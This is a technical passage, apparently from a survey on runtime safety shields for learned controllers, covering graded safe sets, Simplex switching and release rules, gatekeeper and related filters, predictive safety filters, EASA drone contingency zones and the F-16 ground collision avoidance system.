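*SOTER* (2018), which presents a programming framework for robots, contains a formal version of most of this for a shield that switches between a learned controller and a backup controller. The framework distinguishes a safe set from a smaller "safer" set, which correspond to $V$ and $N$ here. With $\Delta$ for the time between two checks, the main requirements are:

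- under the backup controller, the system never leaves $V$;
- from every state in $V$, the backup controller brings the system into $N$ within a finite time and keeps it there for at least $\Delta$;
- from every state in $N$, no sequence of commands can take the system out of $V$ within $2\Delta$.

The look-ahead covers two periods so that the backup controller can act before the system leaves $V$. The only thing the engineer needs to know about the learned controller is the range of commands it can issue. The safety proof doesn't use the requirement to return to $N$, which exists so that the learned controller can resume control. A drone that hovered forever after its backup controller first took over would still satisfy the theorem.

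The graded car comes close to meeting these requirements but fails at low speed. A car standing with its bumper against the wall has $r = 0$ by convention, so it belongs to the normal set, yet a single request to accelerate would cause a collision. The two boundaries meet at that point and leave no room for a reaction. Suppose the controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared and the shield checks every tenth of a second. In two periods a car at speed $v$ can gain 0.6 metres per second and cover $0.2v + 0.06$ metres. If the normal set starts at $v^2/4 + c$ instead of $v^2/4$, the car is still in the kernel afterwards as long as

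$$\frac{v^2}{4} + c - 0.2v - 0.06 \ \ge\ \frac{(v+0.6)^2}{10}$$

The largest $c$ needed is 0.27, at a speed of about 1.1 metres per second, so 27 centimetres of extra room fixes the grading at every speed. But a car that stops 10 centimetres from the wall is now outside the normal set, and braking cannot bring it back, so the backup controller must be able to reverse the car.

Another approach is to choose a normal set that the system never leaves under the main controller. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler, 2024) does this for industrial controllers that engineers have already tuned and tested at some expense. The filter passes every command unchanged inside a "nominal region". The paper proves that the existing controller keeps the system in this region, and that the filter returns the system to it in finite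 time from the surrounding "transitional region". The proofs require polynomial formulas for both the system and the controller, and the case study is a power converter with three state variables. A large neural network has no such formula, so for most learned controllers the designer will have to rely on a guaranteed return to the normal set.

The fourth condition deals with noise. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its speed sensor is off by up to 0.2 metres per second either way, the measured boundary of the normal set moves between 24 and 26 metres. A car 25 metres from the wall may then switch grade at every check. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in safety filters. Small fluctuations near the boundary switch the constraints on and off,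 which makes the commands jerky and wears out the actuators.

The usual remedy is **hysteresis**, which means using a stricter threshold for relaxing the limits than for tightening them. The car's shield could tighten the limits when $r$ rises above 2 and relax them only when $r$ falls to 1.5. In the example with the car at 15 metres, this delays the release from 0.85 to 1.07 seconds. Jäger and colleagues likewise return control only when the system is well inside the region from which their backup controller can recover. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead requires the backup controller to stay in control for a minimum time.

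The width of the band is a matter of judgement. *SOTER* leaves the choice to the programmer and notes that a large normal set gives the learned controller more time in control but makes frequent switching more likely. Schneeberger and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a wider transitional region makes the return smoother but leaves less space where the filter does not intervene.

### Removing actions can create doomed states

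A designer who grades states as normal, cautionary or unsafe will also want to ban some actions in the cautionary band. Each ban risks shrinking the kernel, which depends on the available actions, and can never enlarge it.

To prove this, let $A(x)$ be the actions available in state $x$, and let $A'(x) \subseteq A(x)$ be those that remain after the ban. Let $V$ and $V'$ be the corresponding kernels.

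1. By definition, some controller that uses only actions from $A'$ keeps the system in $V'$ under every assumed disturbance.
2. The same controller is available when all the actions in $A$ are allowed, so $V'$ is controlled invariant without the ban too.
3. $V$ is the largest controlled invariant set inside $K$ without the ban, so $V' \subseteq V$.

Grading by effort relies on this result. The car's normal set is the kernel for a car that may never brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. This set is controlled invariant by construction, and by the proof it lies inside the full kernel. The same method works for any machine with a strong and a mild version of its controls, but it requires computing two kernels instead of one.

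The result also explains how a cautious rule can cause a crash. If the wall is replaced by an obstacle that the car clears by moving 2 metres to the side, and the car can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared, the swerve takes one second, since $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 \cdot 1^2 = 2$. At 20 metres per second the car covers 20 metres in that time, while full braking would take 40 metres. A car 30 metres from the obstacle can therefore escape only by swerving. A rule against sudden steering near obstacles would make a crash unavoidable there, and at every other distance between 20 and 40 metres at that speed. Below 10 metres per second the rule would do no harm, because the car needs less room to brake than to swerve.

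In a discrete-time model, a ban on some actions leaves the kernel $V$ unchanged if every state in $V$ still has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in $V$, because $V$ is then controlled invariant under the ban as well. The designer can therefore restrict risky actions in the band as strictly as they like, provided every state keeps such an action. A ban on accelerating passes this test for the car and the obstacle, but it would fail for a car stalled halfway across a railway line, which has to accelerate to get clear. The safest check is to recompute the kernel with the band's limits in place and confirm that no state has dropped out.

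### Margin instead of effort

A designer can also use one of the sets $\{x : V(x) \ge c\}$ from the previous section as the normal set, where $V(x)$ is the safety value function. A single computation yields all of these sets.

Because $c$ is a distance in metres for the car, a fixed margin gives less warning the faster the car goes. With $c = 2$, the band is 2 metres wide at every speed, so a coasting car crosses it in 0.2 seconds at 10 metres per second and in 0.1 seconds at 20. The band from the effort grading is 15 metres wide at 10 metres per second and 60 at 20, so coasting across it takes 1.5 and 3 seconds. Effort therefore seems the better scale for fast vehicles, while margin is reasonable for slow machines or for quantities such as temperature where a fixed buffer makes sense.

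### Grading by probability

So far the shield has treated every possible disturbance alike. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the probabilities in a Markov decision process to sort the states. The risk of a state $s$ is the probability of breaking the safety rule within the next $h$ steps if the controller follows the safest possible policy:

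$$\text{risk}(s,h) = \min_\pi \ P_\pi(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps from } s)$$

The risk of an action $a$ averages the risk of the states it can lead to:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\ \text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

The user sets a threshold $\epsilon$, and an action counts as safe if its risk is at most $\epsilon$. Every state then falls into one of four categories.

| Category | Rule already broken? | Safe actions | The shield permits |
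|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | no | all | every action |
| Critical | no | some | the safe actions |
| Dangerous | no | none | the action with the lowest risk |
| Unsafe | yes | not applicable | nothing |

The grid car model from the previous section is deterministic, so every risk is 0 or 1. Of its 28 states, 9 are safe: those in which the car stands still with at least one free cell, or moves at speed 1 with at least four. Another 9 are critical, and the 10 doomed states are dangerous. The safe and critical states together make up the kernel. The same correspondence holds for any finite model if the user sets $\epsilon = 0$ and an unlimited horizon. With a threshold above zero, a dangerous state is not necessarily doomed. If $\epsilon$ is 7.5 per cent, a state whose best action fails 8 per cent of the time is dangerous, although the system would usually survive it. Small risks add up over many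 steps, as a later section explains.

Rieder and colleagues used that threshold in a grid world of slippery ice with holes, where every move has a 5 per cent chance of going in a different direction. In one state, their shield blocked a step north because the paths from there into a hole had a combined probability of 8 per cent. Computing the shield took from 0.15 seconds for a 5 by 5 grid to 15.4 seconds for a 50 by 50 grid.

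They mainly wanted to make shields easier to understand. A shield is normally a huge lookup table, which they replace with small decision trees. One tree sorts the states into the four categories, and further trees give the permitted actions within a category. In a simulated three-lane highway with variable speed, the table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The category tree had 57 nodes, and the action trees averaged 45. Small trees are probably easier to read than large ones, but these figures measure only size. They leave a study with human users to future work.

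Under one rule from the highway trees, the shield forbids a lane change when another car is alongside. Because the ban applies only in that situation, the car can still change lanes to escape danger in other situations.

The categories have a drawback for grading states, because they depend on which actions are available. A grid car standing against the wall is in no danger, but it counts as critical because "speed up" is one of its options. If a designer adds a reckless action to every state, all the safe states become critical even though the environment has not changed. The scheme also does not distinguish a state where one of five actions is bad from a state where four are. The four categories are a good way to show an operator where the shield will interfere, but they do not guarantee that the system ever returns from a critical state to a safe one. A designer who wants a sound cautionary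 band has to check that separately.

### Grading by derivative

The method of Cano and colleagues for limiting speed, acceleration and jerk also produces a nested hierarchy. At the lowest level, the car must only avoid the wall. The next levels add limits on speed, then acceleration, then jerk. The level with $i$ rules uses a window of the last $i$ positions, and a window is winning if the controller can obey all the rules of that level forever.

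Cano and colleagues prove that both the windows and the actions shrink as rules are added. If a window is winning at one level, it is still winning at the level below once its oldest position has been dropped, and every action permitted at the higher level is also permitted at the lower one. Their algorithm uses this to avoid work:

1. Find the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, and the actions that are safe there.
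2. For the next level, list only those windows that obey the new rule and whose most recent part was winning at the level below.
3. In each listed window, consider only the actions that the level below permits. Keep an action if every possible outcome leads to another listed window.
4. Remove windows that have no action left, delete the actions that could lead to them, and repeat until nothing changes.
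5. Move on to the next level with the windows that remain.

The resulting shield is identical to the one produced by solving all the rules at once. Besides the large grid in the previous section, Cano and colleagues tested nine other problems with a limit of one minute each. The level-by-level method was faster than their direct method on six of them, including one that the direct method didn't finish. It was slightly slower on two, and neither method finished the last. At best, it was about four times as fast, taking 0.3 seconds instead of 1.2. On another problem, memory use fell from 789 to 132 megabytes.

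Cano and colleagues always enforce the complete set of rules, but a designer could also use the levels to grade states. In their model, the controller directly sets the distance travelled in each step, so without an acceleration rule the car could go from full speed to a standstill at once. The outer boundary should therefore come from a level that includes the real limits of the brakes. A further rule limiting jerk, for the passengers' comfort, could define the normal set. In the cautionary band, the car could still avoid the wall, but only by braking more abruptly than the comfort rule allows.

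In simulations of a car approaching a wall, shields with more rules kept the car away from high speeds and sharp turns, so its trips took longer.

### A test case: where drones may fly in Europe

Aviation authorities also grade states, and their scheme for drones looks much like the designs above. The current official text is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) document *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). It contains version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which EASA adapted from the work of an international group of regulators. The June 2026 edition of EASA's consolidated drone rules also includes it.

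The scheme applies to operations with moderate risk. The operator draws three zones on a map:

- The **flight geography**, in green, is the space for normal flight under standard procedures.
- The **contingency volume**, in yellow, surrounds it. A drone that enters it is in an "abnormal situation", and the crew must bring it back or land it safely.
- The **ground risk buffer**, in red, is a strip of ground around the other two. A drone that leaves the contingency volume counts as out of control, and its flight should end before it gets past this strip.

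The flight geography and the contingency volume together form the operational volume. The flight geography and the operational volume are therefore two nested permitted sets, as in the convention above. The red zone is a buffer meant to limit harm after a failure. It is not a third permitted set, because a drone above it has already left the operational volume, which counts as failure here.

EASA gives a formula for the minimum width of the contingency volume. For a multirotor that stops in the air, it is

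$$S_{CV} = S_{GNSS} + S_{Pos} + S_K + V_0\,t_R + \frac{V_0^2}{2g\tan\Theta}$$

The first three terms allow for errors in satellite positioning (3 metres), in holding position (3 metres) and in the map (1 metre). The fourth is the distance flown during the reaction time $t_R$, which is one second by default. The last is the stopping distance at the maximum pitch angle $\Theta$. At a top speed $V_0$ of 10 metres per second and a pitch angle of 45 degrees, the sum is 3 + 3 + 1 + 10 + 5.1 = 22.1 metres. At 20 metres per second, it is 47.4 metres. For a fixed-wing aircraft, the formula uses the turn radius instead of the stopping distance, and at 30 metres per second the contingency volume has to be 195.9 metres wide.

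The yellow zone is thus a fixed distance, like the car's 12-metre warning zone, but it avoids that zone's failure at high speed because the operator sizes it for the highest speed the drone may fly. A slower drone therefore gets more room than it needs.

The scheme ensures that a recovery is always available only if the crew reacts promptly. The zones are defined by position alone. A multirotor flying outward at 10 metres per second, 4 metres from the outer edge, is still in the yellow zone, but it needs 5.1 metres to stop. In the terms used here, the operational volume is the constraint set, and the kernel is a smaller set that depends on velocity. The formula compensates by assuming that the crew reacts within a second of the drone leaving the green zone. The drone can then stop with 7 metres to spare, which the formula reserves for errors. If the crew reacts more than 0.7 seconds late,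 a drone at full speed can use up that reserve. The formula also has no term for wind.

Some of EASA's definitions depend on more than the drone's location. An abnormal situation can arise in the middle of the green zone, for instance when engine performance drops. A drone can also count as out of control inside the operational volume if no contingency procedure can help it, or if it is in a situation "whose outcome highly relies on providence", which is close to a definition of a doomed state.

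Once control is lost, the crew may cut the power and let the drone fall, which would make no sense in normal flight. The list of permitted actions therefore does not simply shrink as the situation worsens. A graded shield may likewise need a last resort that it allows only in the worst grade.

The guidance requires contingency procedures that return the drone to the flight geography or end the flight safely. Crews practise these procedures, but no theorem guarantees that they will work. A drone becomes abnormal when it leaves the green zone, and recovery aims to bring it back across the same boundary. An automated system hovering near that boundary could switch repeatedly between normal and abnormal in a gust, so its designer would have to add a stricter threshold for returning to normal.

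An operator with a limited site can also compute the zones from the outside in, much as an algorithm finds a kernel by removing states from the constraint set. The multirotor from the example might fly at up to 100 metres over a closed field 400 metres wide. EASA's simple rule makes the ground risk buffer about as wide as the contingency volume is high, in this case 113.9 metres. Subtracting the buffer and 22.1 metres of contingency volume from each side leaves a flight geography 128 metres wide. Calculating how far the drone would travel as it falls reduces the buffer to 48.8 metres, which leaves 258 metres for normal flight.

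## When should a backup controller take over?

EASA's drone scheme relies on a crew that reacts within a second of the drone leaving its normal zone. A shield can make the same decision many times a second, provided it has a backup controller to hand over to. The standard design for this is the **Simplex architecture**, which goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has three parts:

- an **advanced controller** that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, which here is the learned controller;
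- a verified backup controller, which many papers call the baseline controller;
- a **decision module**, also verified, that chooses at every check which of the two drives the machine.

Most of the difficulty lies in the decision module's rule for when to switch. The learned controller gets little use if the module switches too early, but if it switches too late, the backup controller takes over when it can no longer prevent a failure.

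### The recoverable set and the time between checks

The **recoverable set** contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set $R$ that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

$$x \in R \ \Rightarrow\ f(x, \beta(x)) \in R$$

where $\beta$ is the backup controller. $R$ is thus forward invariant under one particular controller, while the viability kernel allows any choice of actions. $R$ always lies inside the kernel, and it fills the kernel only if the backup is as good as possible, as full braking is for a car facing a wall.

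The decision module can't wait until the state reaches the edge of $R$, because it only looks at the state at intervals. Take the car that brakes at up to $a = 5$ metres per second squared, with its margin $m = d - v^2/(2a)$. If the learned controller can accelerate at up to $p$ and the module checks every $\Delta$ seconds, the car can cover $v\Delta + \tfrac12 p\Delta^2$ metres before the next check. It also gains speed, which lengthens its stopping distance. Between them, the two effects reduce the margin by up to

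$$\left(v\Delta + \tfrac12 p\Delta^2\right)\left(1 + \frac{p}{a}\right)$$

At 10 metres per second, with $p = 3$ and a check every tenth of a second, this comes to $1.015 \times 1.6 = 1.62$ metres. The car travels about one metre of that between checks, and the other 0.61 metres is extra stopping distance. If the module switched only when the margin reached zero, the margin could be one centimetre at one check and 1.61 metres too short at the next. Even with full braking from then on, the car would hit the wall at about 4 metres per second.

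The backup controller therefore has to take over while the state is still inside $R$, with a margin that depends on speed and the checking rate. At 20 metres per second, with ten checks per second, the possible loss is 3.2 metres. Raising the rate to a hundred checks per second reduces the possible loss at 10 metres per second to 16 centimetres.

Two common switching rules account for how much the state can change in one control period. The rule in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) shrinks the recoverable set $R$ by the largest possible change in one period and switches when the state is outside the smaller set. It can be applied without knowing the controller's next command. Phan and colleagues explain a second rule, in which the module simulates the proposed command for one period and switches only if the result lies outside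 $R$.

The second rule is more permissive. Suppose the car is 11.2 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, so that its margin is 1.2 metres, and the learned controller requests coasting. Under the first rule the backup controller takes over, because full throttle could use up 1.62 metres of margin. Under the second rule the car may coast, because coasting uses exactly 1 metre. At the next check only 0.2 metres of margin are left, and the backup controller takes over if the learned controller requests anything gentler than braking at about 4 metres per second squared.

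### Looking ahead for a collision is not enough

One popular rule does not use the recoverable set. The module predicts where the learned controller will take the system over the next few seconds, either by simulating one trajectory or by computing every state the system could reach. If the prediction contains no unsafe state, the learned controller keeps control. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that this rule does not guarantee safety, even when the prediction is perfect.

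Their counterexample has three states. The system starts in state A, where the backup controller would keep it. The learned controller moves it to state B, and from B both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A module that checks one step ahead lets the system enter B, since B itself is not unsafe. Checking two steps ahead would catch the problem here, but any fixed horizon fails if the chain of states leading unavoidably from B to the unsafe state is long enough.

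The rule can fail for the car as well. At 20 metres per second, a module that predicts one second ahead detects no collision until the wall is 20 metres away. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 14 metres per second. A two-second horizon would be just long enough for a car coasting at this speed, but the engineer has to work out the stopping distance to know that, which amounts to working out the recoverable set.

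Miller and colleagues also tested two versions of the rule in simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, and report that safety violations were common. To fix this, the module should allow the learned controller's command only if the next state lies in $R$. A short induction shows that a system starting in $R$ then stays there. If the current state is in $R$, an allowed command leads to a state in $R$ by the test, and the backup controller's command does so by the definition of $R$.

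The repaired rule can be too cautious. Suppose the example is changed so that the learned controller leads from B back to A, while the backup still fails in B. The recoverable set $R$ is then just A, so the module never lets the system leave A, even though using the learned controller at every step would be safe. This happens because $R$ depends only on what the backup can do, so the rule doesn't account for the learned controller's ability to get out of a difficult state by itself.

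A designer can restore some of this freedom by providing several backup controllers. Jäger and colleagues let the learned controller continue as long as at least one backup can recover from the predicted next state. They compute the recoverable regions in advance, separately for different ranges of path curvature, and at run time combine those that match the path ahead. On their delivery robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

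Miller and colleagues instead train the decision module by reinforcement learning. The module earns a reward for each step under the learned controller and pays a penalty for entering an unsafe state. They calculate a minimum penalty and prove that, with a penalty at least that large, the best-scoring switching rule is safe if any safe rule exists. In several of their tests, the trained module used the learned controller far more often than the look-ahead rules did and caused no violations. But training may not find the best-scoring rule. In one scenario, they needed a network with 1,024 units per layer, rather than the standard 512, to get a safe module. A neural network that decides when to switch also needs its own safety proof, and the shield was supposed to avoid the need to prove a neural network safe.

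### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stayed off after a switch until someone re-enabled it. That makes sense after a software fault, but a delivery robot that once came too close to a kerb should be able to finish its route. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep the backup running until a stated release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control to the learned controller as soon as the system is back in the safe set.

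Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the learned controller, both stricter than having no current reason to switch to the backup. The module can simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and return control if no new switch would occur in that time, or it can wait until the state is far enough from the switching boundary. They used the distance rule for a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At top speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, and it gives up control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs.

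The release condition affects how well the machine performs but cannot make it unsafe, provided that the module never hands back control in a state where it would immediately switch to the backup again. A poor condition can still leave the machine stuck. Suppose the backup takes over a car at 10 metres per second with a margin of 1.6 metres. Full braking keeps the margin constant, so a condition that required a larger margin would never release the car. However, a burst of throttle uses up less margin at lower speeds. If the module hands back control once the car could take half a second of full throttle and still stop, the learned controller resumes at 1.25 metres per second. Mehmood and colleagues similarly require several times the margin that a single control period can use up.

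Phan and colleagues simulate an artificial pancreas in which a learned controller doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. Insulin cannot be removed once the patient has received it, so the backup controller switches the pump off. A state is recoverable if blood sugar will not fall below 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off. This protects against an overdose, but blood sugar will eventually rise too high if the pump stays off, so the learned controller must regain control. The switching module returns control when a simulation of the next ten time units shows no new switch to the backup. While the backup is in charge, the learned controller also trains on its own rejected commands; a later section covers how this affects its performance.

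### Checking each plan instead of the backup controller

So far the backup controller has had to be verified in advance, which is hard for just the kind of controller that would make a good backup, such as one that replans around moving traffic. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. Their decision module always holds a complete stored plan that it has already checked. Each cycle then runs as follows:

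1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends this command into a full sequence that is meant to end somewhere safe.
3. The module simulates the sequence. It accepts it only if every state along the way is safe and the system stays safe forever if it keeps repeating the last command.
4. If the module accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the old plan and sends out the first command. Otherwise it sends out the next command of the old plan.

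Safety follows by induction, since the module only replaces one safe plan with another. The backup controller can be a neural network, and it can be wrong. It can also be slow, because the module continues with the old plan if a check takes too long. Only the model, the checking code and an initial safe plan have to be trusted.

The main test was a simulation of F-16 fighters that start evenly spaced on a circle and all fly towards the centre. As the backup controller, Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which they had adapted from two-aircraft encounters to larger groups. The starting plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft, which the rule required to be at least 1,500 feet.

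| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on much wider detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex changed their straight paths only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required. In the test with 15 aircraft, they flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

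The module must also check that a plan stays safe after its last command. Here it required all aircraft to be flying nearly level by then, with every pairwise distance having grown for several seconds. That is enough because the squared distance between two aircraft on straight courses at constant speed is a quadratic function of time that opens upwards, so once it starts growing, it never shrinks.

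The test used the same simulator for the checks and for the simulated world, so there was no model error. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If it processed 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each aircraft in a two-second control interval, so a real system would need faster or parallel code. Uncertainty is also a problem because a stored sequence of commands does not react to gusts. Mehmood and colleagues handled uncertainty in a separate example with seven ground robots by computing all the positions each robot might reach. This took about 2 milliseconds, but the sets of possible positions grew with every step of the plan.

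### Three filters built on one backup manoeuvre

Three other methods also check a backup at run time, but they use a fixed backup controller, such as full braking. Kim and colleagues describe all three in a common notation. Each needs a set $S_0$ that the backup never leaves once inside (for the car, standing still) and a time $T_B$ within which the backup should reach it.

**Model predictive shielding** asks whether the learned controller may act for one more period:

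1. Simulate the learned controller for one period $\Delta$.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup for $T_B$.
3. If the whole trajectory stays in the constraint set and ends in $S_0$, let the learned controller act. Otherwise start the backup now.

**gatekeeper** (its developers write it in lower case) runs the same test for many switching times:

1. Choose the longest switching time $T_S$ under consideration, say six seconds.
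2. Simulate the learned controller for $T_S$ and then the backup for $T_B$.
3. If the trajectory fails the test, try a shorter $T_S$. Stop at the first one that passes.
4. If some $T_S$ above zero passes, let the learned controller act; it has permission until $T_S$ runs out or the filter finds a later switching time. If none passes, start the backup.

**Backup barrier functions** correct the command instead of choosing between two controllers:

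1. Simulate the backup from the current state and record the safety margin at a number of points along the trajectory, including the distance from the edge of $S_0$ at the end.
2. For each point, calculate how fast the current command would make that margin shrink.
3. Send out the command closest to the requested one for which no margin shrinks faster than a limit allows. The next section explains how this limit works.

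With this last method the backup controller never drives the machine. It only defines the set in which the filter keeps the system.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a level crossing that starts 10 metres ahead and is 5 metres wide. The car must not stop on the crossing. The backup is full braking, which stops the car in 10 metres. If the car brakes now, it stops at the edge of the crossing. If it coasts for another tenth of a second, it stops a metre into the crossing. Model predictive shielding therefore brakes now, and does so on every attempt, because the car's stopping point has to move across the crossing before it can reach the far side. Backup barrier functions have the same problem, so neither filter ever lets the car cross at town speeds.

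gatekeeper also considers coasting for more than half a second and then braking, which brings the car to a stop beyond the crossing. That trajectory passes the test, so the car may go. It would also solve the second example of Miller and colleagues, where the learned controller passes through B and returns to A. However, for that half second there is no safe way to brake, and the guarantee depends on the learned controller doing what the simulation predicted. A network with random outputs, or one that reacts to camera images the simulator cannot produce, would be hard to predict for six seconds. Storing the predicted commands and replaying them, as in Black-Box Simplex, removes the dependence on the network but not on the model of the car.

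Kim and colleagues compare the methods by their **filter-inactive sets**, the states in which each filter passes the requested command unchanged. They prove two inclusions:

- Every state in which model predictive shielding is inactive is also one in which gatekeeper is inactive, as long as gatekeeper's search covers at least one period. The reason is simply that one period is among the switching times that gatekeeper tries.
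- If the backup barrier function is inactive in a state and in all nearby states of its safe set, gatekeeper is inactive there too. The system can then follow the main controller for a short time without leaving the set from which the backup works, and any such time is a valid $T_S$.

The second result does not cover states at the edge of the inactive region. It also assumes that switching times can be arbitrarily short. The gatekeeper implementation tries only whole multiples of the control period, so small exceptions are possible in practice.

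To visualize the sets, they used the robot whose task and backup lead past opposite sides of a round obstacle. The robot is a planar double integrator, so its commands set its acceleration in two directions. It moves at 2 metres per second and can accelerate at only 0.5 metres per second squared along each axis, so it needs 4 metres to stop. They computed the viability kernel over all four state variables as a benchmark and plotted the sets for this one velocity. The inactive set for gatekeeper was visibly larger than the other two because it also allows for later switches.

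Two further simulations measured the effect on a task. In one, a robot had to get through a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept along it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could avoid the obstacle only by moving into a pocket in the side wall. In the other, a car drove along a clear lane, and its backup manoeuvre was to move to a lane on the far side of another vehicle.

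| | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: main controller left alone | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: goal reached | no | no | yes |
| Hallway: time per step | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Highway: main controller left alone | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: time per step | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. On the highway, they made the car change lanes for no reason. Testing gatekeeper's switching times in parallel cut its hallway time to 1.3 milliseconds as well. The figures average only five runs per scenario, the main controllers were conventional rather than learned, and one of the paper's authors also helped develop gatekeeper. The ranking still fits the theorems. gatekeeper loses most of its advantage if the longest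 switching time is too short or the steps between switching times are too coarse.

### Letting an optimiser find the plan

All three filters depend on a backup manoeuvre that someone chose beforehand. A **predictive safety filter** searches for a new one in every cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the search as an optimisation problem. Given the current state $x_0$ and the requested command $u_{\text{req}}$, the filter looks for $N$ commands that solve

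$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \ \|u_{\text{req}} - u_0\|$$

subject to, for every step $i$ of the plan,

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \qquad x_i \in K, \qquad u_i \in U, \qquad x_N \in S_T$$

Here $K$ is the constraint set, $U$ contains the commands the machine can carry out, and $S_T$ is a terminal set in which a known controller can keep the system safe. A further constraint limits the plan to states and commands for which the model is reliable. The filter sends only $u_0$ to the machine, then solves the problem again one cycle later. If a safe plan starts with the requested command, the minimum is zero and the filter passes the command unchanged.

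For the car, $S_T$ could be the set of states where it is stopped in front of the wall. Full braking from 10 metres per second takes two seconds, so with steps of a tenth of a second the plan must have at least 20 steps. With only 10 steps, the problem would have no solution at that speed even if the wall were a kilometre away.

This kind of filter works only if its planning problem stays solvable as the machine runs. Suppose the filter has found the plan $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and the machine carries out $u_0$. If the model is exact, the machine reaches the planned state $x_1$, and the remaining commands $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ still lead safely into $S_T$. If $S_T$ is also invariant under its controller, the filter can append that controller's command, which keeps the system in $S_T$ and makes the plan $N$ steps long again. So if the problem is solvable at the start, it stays solvable at every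 later step.

Wabersich and Zeilinger require slightly less. Their terminal controller has to keep the system safe but may let it leave $S_T$, so the $N$-step problem can become unsolvable. When this happens, the filter tries to solve the problem with $N-1$ steps, then $N-2$, and so on. If it finds no $N$-step plan in the meantime, the system reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

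When the model has errors, the same argument requires a safety margin. Wabersich and Zeilinger add one by tightening the constraints progressively towards the end of the plan. In their test, a controller had to learn to swing a simulated pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With their settings, the limits at the end of the 20-step plan were about 38 per cent tighter than at the start. The controller learned the task in eight attempts without a violation, while the same learning method without the filter broke the limits.

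Unlike a fixed backup, the optimiser can select braking in one situation and swerving in another, but the computation is harder. For nonlinear systems the problem is usually not convex, so a solver may miss a plan that exists, and Jäger and colleagues note that it is difficult to guarantee an upper limit on the solving time. If the solver finds no plan or takes too long, the filter can follow the rest of the last plan, but only if it has stored that part and the machine has stayed close to it.

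Recent versions also consider alternatives to the learned controller's preferred action. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) describes a filter for a parking controller that proposes four weighted manoeuvres, one for each parking space. The filter looks for a safe trajectory that is likely under the weighted mixture of all four. In 50 simulated layouts where a wall blocked the preferred side, a filter that followed only the top-ranked manoeuvre never reached a space. Over all 100 layouts, the mixture-based filter succeeded 99 times with the longer of two planning horizons and had no collisions.

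The optimisation problem has no terminal set, so the usual argument for feasibility does not apply. This hardly matters in the simulation, because the car can drop from any speed to zero in a single step, so any plan that is safe for the first few steps can end with the car standing still. A car with real brakes would need the terminal condition. Without it, the car could follow a collision-free two-second plan into a state from which it cannot stop in time.

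### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, has the same structure as Simplex, with a human in place of the learned controller. Its backup is always the same roll and pull-up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system had been on the jets since autumn 2014, less than two years before the incident. The rescue is good evidence that such a takeover can work on a real aircraft in an extreme state, but one case is not enough to estimate how often the system acts needlessly or too late.

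The incident also shows how late a takeover can come. The instructor first told the student to recover when the jet was at 12,500 feet. A voice in the cockpit warned "altitude" just before the jet fell through 11,000 feet, and the system took control at about the time of the instructor's third call, at 9,000 feet. At the jet's average rate of descent, waiting little more than three seconds longer would have used up all the height left after the recovery.

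An earlier takeover would have left more room, but fighter pilots also dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that interrupted every steep-looking dive would interfere with their work, and they might well switch it off. So Hobbs and colleagues list freedom from nuisance activations among the properties such a system needs, and they treat the pilot's ability to turn it off as a separate design question.

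## How can restrictions tighten gradually as danger nears?

The F-16's ground collision system does nothing until very late and then takes over completely. For a car with passengers or a robot working beside people, starting earlier and correcting more gently is usually better. The standard tool for this is a **control barrier function**, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe set.

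### A speed limit on the approach

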